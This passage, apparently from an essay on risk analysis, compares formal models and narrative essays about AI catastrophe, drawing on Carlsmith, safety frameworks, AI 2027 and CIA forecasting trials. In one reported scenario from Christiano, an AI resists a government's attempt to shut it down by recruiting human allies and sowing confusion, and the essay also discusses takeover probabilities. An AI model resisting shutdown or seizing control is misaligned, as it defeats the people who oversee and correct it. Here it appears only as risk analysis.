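A model may have helped resolve a dispute over oil platforms off the California coast. For decades, oil companies, environmental groups, fishermen and government agencies had argued about whether platforms that stopped producing oil should be removed completely or have their lower parts left in place as artificial reefs. According to the team that rebuilt Carlsmith's argument in Analytica, a model helped people focus on specific assumptions and options, and 20 of the 22 organisations involved accepted the same plan. In 2010 the state passed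 a law that allows partial removal.

An example shows how a model could cause this. Suppose we score each option from 0 to 100 on three criteria, using invented numbers.

| | Low cost | Marine life | Clear seabed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete removal | 0 | 20 | 100 |
| Partial removal | 80 | 90 | 50 |

If a group gives a clear seabed a weight of w and splits the rest equally between the other two criteria, complete removal scores 10 + 90w and partial removal scores 85 − 35w. The scores are equal when w is 0.6, and partial removal scores higher when w is lower. A fishing group that gives a clear seabed half the weight and an oil company that gives it a tenth should therefore both choose partial removal, even though they disagree about what matters. Without the calculation, they might never find out that their disagreement doesn't affect the decision.

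We should treat the story with some caution because it comes from people with a stake in the method, at least one of whom works for the company that sells Analytica. Partial removal also saves the oil companies a lot of money, and the law gives the state a share of the savings, so many of the parties had other reasons to agree. Their agreement also doesn't show that the model's estimates of cost or marine life were accurate.

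The dispute was also easier to model than AI risk. Biologists could count the fish around the platforms, engineers could estimate the cost of removing the platforms, and everyone knew what the options were. The groups differed mainly in their priorities, whereas Carlsmith and Soares both want to avoid a catastrophe but disagree about how likely it is. Carlsmith originally put the probability at about 5%, and Soares put it at about 77%. A similar model could still help if it showed that a safety measure was worth taking at either probability.

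## Who uses the models, and why others do not

In a 2023 interview, which he shared in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (Cowen, 2023), the economist Tyler Cowen argued that people who fear AI need to make a more convincing case. With Covid or climate change, he said, anyone can look at the models, and researchers test them against data. For AI catastrophe, he said, "there isn't a single model done" after some 20 years of serious discussion. Instead, he saw very long online essays that piled up arguments and made readers anxious.

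Readers on online forums replied with a list of models. Several, such as Ajeya Cotra's estimate of the computing power a human-level system would need, were about the arrival of advanced AI and the economic growth that might follow. Another reader objected that these models end with a transformed economy and don't include AI killing anyone. For that step, people cited Carlsmith's six premises and a similar argument by the philosopher David Chalmers.

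Cowen was wrong that no model existed. Barrett and Baum had published their fault tree seven years earlier, and Carlsmith his chain two years earlier. But Cowen also wanted models tested against data, and no model of AI catastrophe meets that condition. One reader thought the demand was unreasonable. Ten million years ago, the reader argued, nobody could have drawn a trend line showing that the descendants of chimpanzees would threaten the descendants of ground sloths, and anyone making the case would have had to tell a speculative story in which apes invent weapons.

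In another essay, Cowen argued that nobody can foresee the effects of a technology as radical as AI, and that society should go ahead with it anyway. The blogger Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* that an unpredictable outcome isn't necessarily safe. He also showed how little we can learn from past cases. None of the roughly one hundred major inventions since the start of farming has killed off humanity, which suggests a risk near zero. But about a dozen times, a more intelligent species has replaced the one it came from, which suggests a risk near 100%. Alexander estimated a 33% chance that AI will cause human extinction, but gave no calculation.

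### What AI companies base their decisions on

Twelve AI developers published safety frameworks after a 2024 summit in Seoul. These documents mostly rely on capability thresholds. If tests show that a system can, for example, help an amateur make a biological weapon, the company promises stronger safeguards or a pause, without having to calculate how likely an attack is.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%. For risk modelling, Meta scored 41% and xAI 31%, while the other ten companies scored between 4% and 29%. No company published probabilities or severity scores for its risks. Meta scored highest because it described specific threats, such as an AI system that breaks into a well-protected company network without human help, and the steps that could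 lead to them. Even the best score was therefore for scenario building, the narrative part of risk modelling, and not for a formal model.

The graders worked for SaferAI, which builds quantitative risk models and helped write one of the twelve frameworks, so they had a stake in the standard they applied. They graded only the frameworks, and a company may do more in private. Anthropic, which scored highest overall, replaced its policy in February 2026, after the grading.

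A capability threshold still involves a judgment about risk, because a company that releases a system below the threshold has in effect accepted the remaining danger. Readers can't see how much danger the company accepted. All twelve companies scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would tolerate.

Cohere's framework excludes the risk of AI systems acting autonomously or copying themselves, partly on the grounds that studies of how likely this is use immature methods and often don't explain clearly how the harm would happen. The criticism is fair, but it supports a wide range of estimates, and treating it as grounds for an estimate of zero is the mistake Alexander accused Cowen of making.

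Legal requirements on AI developers have grown. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice must model and estimate the most serious risks and send their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework, including for systems they use only internally, and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework. Jackson and colleagues point out that both the code and the law leave the methods largely undefined. The California law may even discourage companies from using numbers, because a promise to keep the yearly chance of a disaster below 0.1% would be much easier to enforce than a promise to avoid "unacceptable" risk.

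### What reaches the public

The scenario AI 2027 describes how AI could go from its state in early 2025 to a takeover by 2030. About a million people visited its webpage in the first few weeks, and videos based on it have had millions of views. US Vice-President JD Vance told the columnist Ross Douthat that he had read it. But most posts about it on Chinese sites drew few readers.

Readers may have missed the intended lesson of *AI 2027*. According to *se gyges response to ai 2027*, a critical essay, people broadly took the scenario as a warning about competition with China, not about unsafe AI. Someone who uses a chain of probabilities like Carlsmith's can also misunderstand a step, but is less likely to mistake what the final number refers to.

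*AI 2027* also had a quantitative model behind it. The AI Futures Project's round-up of reactions to *AI 2027* includes an exchange with a YouTube critic who thought that AI systems' test scores overstated what they could do in real work. One of the scenario's co-authors pointed him to a separate forecast that estimates this gap. The critic had already seen it, and replied that it left out two of his four main concerns and assumed away a third. He could be that specific because the forecast stated its assumptions. Most people who know the scenario have probably never opened the forecast, so a formal model can affect the debate without the scenario's readers knowing that the model exists.

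The best-known public statement about AI risk is a single sentence, published by the Center for AI Safety in 2023, that compares the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war without using a model or a story. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, note that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated its warning in a speech to the European Parliament that September. They also reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found bold claims that often lacked support, including speculative calculations of when a catastrophe would become unavoidable. So a calculation in a journal article may rest on inputs no better than an essayist's.

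Experts also tend to estimate the risk without a model. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI and recently joined the board of its foundation, gave three lectures in Toronto in November 2026. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his opening claim that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. He supported this partly with scenarios. In one, reported in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026), a government tries to shut down a dangerous system, which recruits human allies and spreads confusion about whether the AI, the government or the technology companies are to blame.

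A week later, in the podcast interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he said the risk over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly above 10% if developers took no precautions that slowed them down. He saw perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year without a slowdown. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that his view had changed partly because AI systems had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month.

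These figures are enough to build a small model. If a takeover within a year requires superintelligence, a risk above 10% and a one in three chance of superintelligence imply that a takeover would follow superintelligence more than 30% of the time (0.10 ÷ 0.33). The three-year figure fits too, since a constant risk of 21% a year adds up to about 50% over three years (1 − 0.79³ ≈ 0.5). Listeners who find 30% too high can tell which claim to question only after doing the division themselves.

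### The CIA's trials

American intelligence agencies faced a similar choice between models and essays in the 1970s. In 1973 the director of the CIA, William Colby, told the agency to experiment with new methods of political analysis. Heuer, who ran the division that tested them, describes the results in *Adapting Academic Methods and Models to Governmental Needs* (1978). The methods included Bayesian statistics, cross-impact analysis and a model of political violence with 18 variables.

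The Bayesian project estimated the chance of war between, for example, Israel and its neighbours. Schweitzer, in *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence*, explains how it worked:

1. Each analyst gave a starting probability to every possible outcome, such as an Israeli attack within 30 days.
2. At regular intervals, the analysts sent in any news they considered relevant, and a coordinator combined it into one list.
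3. Working alone, each analyst judged how likely each item would be if an attack was coming, and how likely if it wasn't.
4. A calculation used these judgments to update that analyst's probabilities.

In Schweitzer's example, an analyst starts with a 10% chance of an attack. An Israeli minister then describes the economy as one of war and scarcity. The analyst thinks this remark would be 99% likely if Israel was planning an attack and 80% likely if it wasn't. The odds of an attack rise from 0.111 to 0.111 × 0.99 ÷ 0.80 = 0.1375, which is a probability of 12%.

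One remark barely changes the probability, but ten independent items of the same strength would raise it to 48%. Schweitzer saw this as an advantage, because people reading the news one item at a time may overlook many small signs that point the same way. But if all ten items came from the same nervous week in the Israeli cabinet, they would be closer to one piece of evidence, and the right probability would be nearer 12%. The coordinators therefore told analysts to rate only one of any set of overlapping items.

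The method assumed, as AI risk modellers do, that people are better at judging single pieces of evidence than at combining them. In *Bayes Theorem for Analysis*, an article on an earlier CIA study, Jack Zlotnick suggested that analysts should judge each piece of evidence and leave it to mathematics to combine them, but he did not expect the method to replace other kinds of analysis.

According to Heuer, analysts typically began anywhere from sceptical to hostile and ended by calling the work interesting and worthwhile. The specialists on Rhodesia liked the cross-impact study. Schweitzer writes that the Bayesian reports required analysts to consider explanations other than their favourite, and often let them trace a disagreement to the meaning of a particular item. The reports also showed the estimates on a simple graph, which readers liked. He admits that this clear presentation may have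 contributed more to the project's success than the method itself.

Some analysts also chose inputs to get the answer they wanted. In the early reports, readers could see which line on the graph belonged to which analyst, and a few analysts adjusted their inputs to move their lines. The coordinators removed the names and added a second graph where analysts could record their hunches under their names. Even when a model's inputs are visible, readers may not see that an analyst chose them to produce a particular result.

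Despite these benefits, Heuer expected the "narrative essay" to remain dominant. Policymakers asked questions that involved many variables nobody could measure, such as what would happen in Yugoslavia after its leader, Tito, died. Analysts saw each event as unique and disliked any method that made them ignore what they knew about a country. Their readers had little time and no patience for jargon. The Bayesian method also needed clearly separate outcomes and a steady supply of evidence. Its reports were at least three days old when they came out, which was too slow for a crisis.

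The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency tried a simpler method in January 1976, when it began adding percentages to the judgments in some of its reports. Marchio (2014), in *If the Weatherman Can*, recounts that the agency then surveyed 750 readers. Most of the 128 who replied liked the percentages, and the agency extended their use, but the practice had probably faded by about 1980. Marchio thinks one of the main reasons was that the officials who had pushed for it left. Other reasons were a lack of training, a failure to track whether the judgments came true, and a fear that percentages would look more precise than they were. Most of the 97 writers and readers of intelligence interviewed for a 1977 study also seemed satisfied with words such as "probably", and none mentioned the numerical experiments as an example to follow.

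### Cost, demand and the reach of stories

Some explanations for the low use of AI risk models, such as the effort they take, have little bearing on whether the models are accurate. The MTAIR team never filled its large map with numbers, and the CIA's Bayesian reports required a panel of analysts, a coordinator and a printing office. But effort can't be the main explanation, because some models take very little. Anyone can put six numbers into Carlsmith's chain in a few minutes, and the Analytica rebuild did the arithmetic in a web browser. People who publish a single figure for the risk could easily publish the steps as well, but they mostly don't.

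A better explanation is that few decisions depend on the models' results. If a company estimates a 3% chance of a disaster but has never said how much risk it will accept, the estimate doesn't tell it what to do. Sarma and colleagues observe that decision-makers have long underused forecasts, partly because forecasts don't show how a decision would change the outcome. Suppose an official is considering a three-month delay to the release of an AI system, and a disaster would cost $10 trillion. A 5% chance of disaster doesn't help her decide. If a model shows that the delay would reduce it to 4%, the delay is worth up to $100 billion. (These figures are invented.)

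By that standard, Christiano's informal numbers are more useful than the single 5% from Carlsmith's formal model, because he gave a higher figure for a world where developers don't slow down. Formal models can also compare scenarios. The ransomware model can show how much a safeguard reduces harm when the user changes the part of the model that the safeguard affects, and Froolow's model of a race between catastrophe and a solution showed how much it would help if advanced AI arrived later.

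The history of other models supports the explanation that people use models when they need the results. US agencies kept using the climate models that Pindyck criticised, because they needed a figure for the cost of carbon. American nuclear regulators rejected the Reactor Safety Study's estimate of overall risk, then made more use of its methods after Three Mile Island, when they needed to know which reactor parts to inspect. At the Defense Intelligence Agency, the use of percentages declined after the officials who had asked for them left.

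Cause and effect could also run the other way. Officials may avoid basing decisions on AI risk models because the models aren't good enough. Murray and colleagues themselves advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions. But officials used the climate models even though those had serious faults too. The European code will help test whether a lack of demand is the main problem. If regulators insist on probability estimates and companies still make decisions without them, the main problem was something else.

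The last of these explanations is that stories spread more widely. AI 2027 reached far more people than a conditional probability table is likely to, and the experiments on jurors suggest that a good story can persuade people even when the evidence stays the same. This explains why the public debate relies on narratives, but not why specialists rarely use models in their own work. A story's popularity also isn't evidence that it is accurate. Formal results can be easy to read too, as the CIA's graphs were, and modellers could put more effort into presenting theirs without changing their models.

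### Structure, precision and feedback

Other explanations give some reason to trust the models less. The most serious is that people disagree about how to structure them. A few of Carlsmith's reviewers were reluctant to accept his six steps, and the CIA's analysts distrusted simplified models for much the same reason. They were right to worry, because a missing link can make every later calculation wrong. An essay can discuss several possible structures without choosing one, and a reader who rejects part of it can still use the rest.

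This doesn't explain everything. Carlsmith also wrote a three-step version of his six-step argument, and even with that shared structure, he estimated the risk at about 5% and Soares at about 77%. People who accept the same structure can learn a lot from comparing their numbers, but few have done so. An essayist who doesn't write down a structure may also have left out an important step, and readers will find the omission harder to notice.

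Distrust of precise figures is a weaker explanation. Analysts at the Defense Intelligence Agency worried that readers would take percentages too seriously, and a model's estimate of 5.1% can likewise look more precise than it is. But most of the readers who answered the agency's survey wanted percentages. In the AI debate, people also state numbers without a model, such as Alexander's 33% and Christiano's 10%, which they would avoid if they distrusted numbers. False precision is mainly a fault in how people present a result, and modellers can reduce it by giving ranges. It counts against the model itself only if those ranges are too narrow, as they were in the Reactor Safety Study.

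The lack of feedback is a good reason for doubt, but it applies to narratives as well. Schweitzer wrote that it was hard to know how well the Bayesian method predicted events until a war broke out during one of the projects, and none did. He was a little too pessimistic, because a quiet record can rule out very high estimates, though it provides little evidence about which low estimate is right. The reports on the Middle East ran for about 20 months. If the chance of hostilities had been 30% in every 30-day period, the probability of 20 quiet periods in a row would have been less than one in a thousand. At 5% it would have been 36%, and at 1%, 82%.

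No essay about AI catastrophe has passed a test like this either, so the lack of feedback can't by itself explain why people prefer essays. It may explain the preference if people hold models to a higher standard, as Cowen did when he asked for models tested against data. Samuel Wilson, who ran the Defense Intelligence Agency during its experiment, wondered why his analysts couldn't give percentages the way weather forecasters do. Forecasters find out the next day whether it rained, but the agency didn't consistently check whether its analysts had been right. People who model ransomware could get that kind of feedback within a year or two if someone collected the data, but people who model the end of human control cannot.
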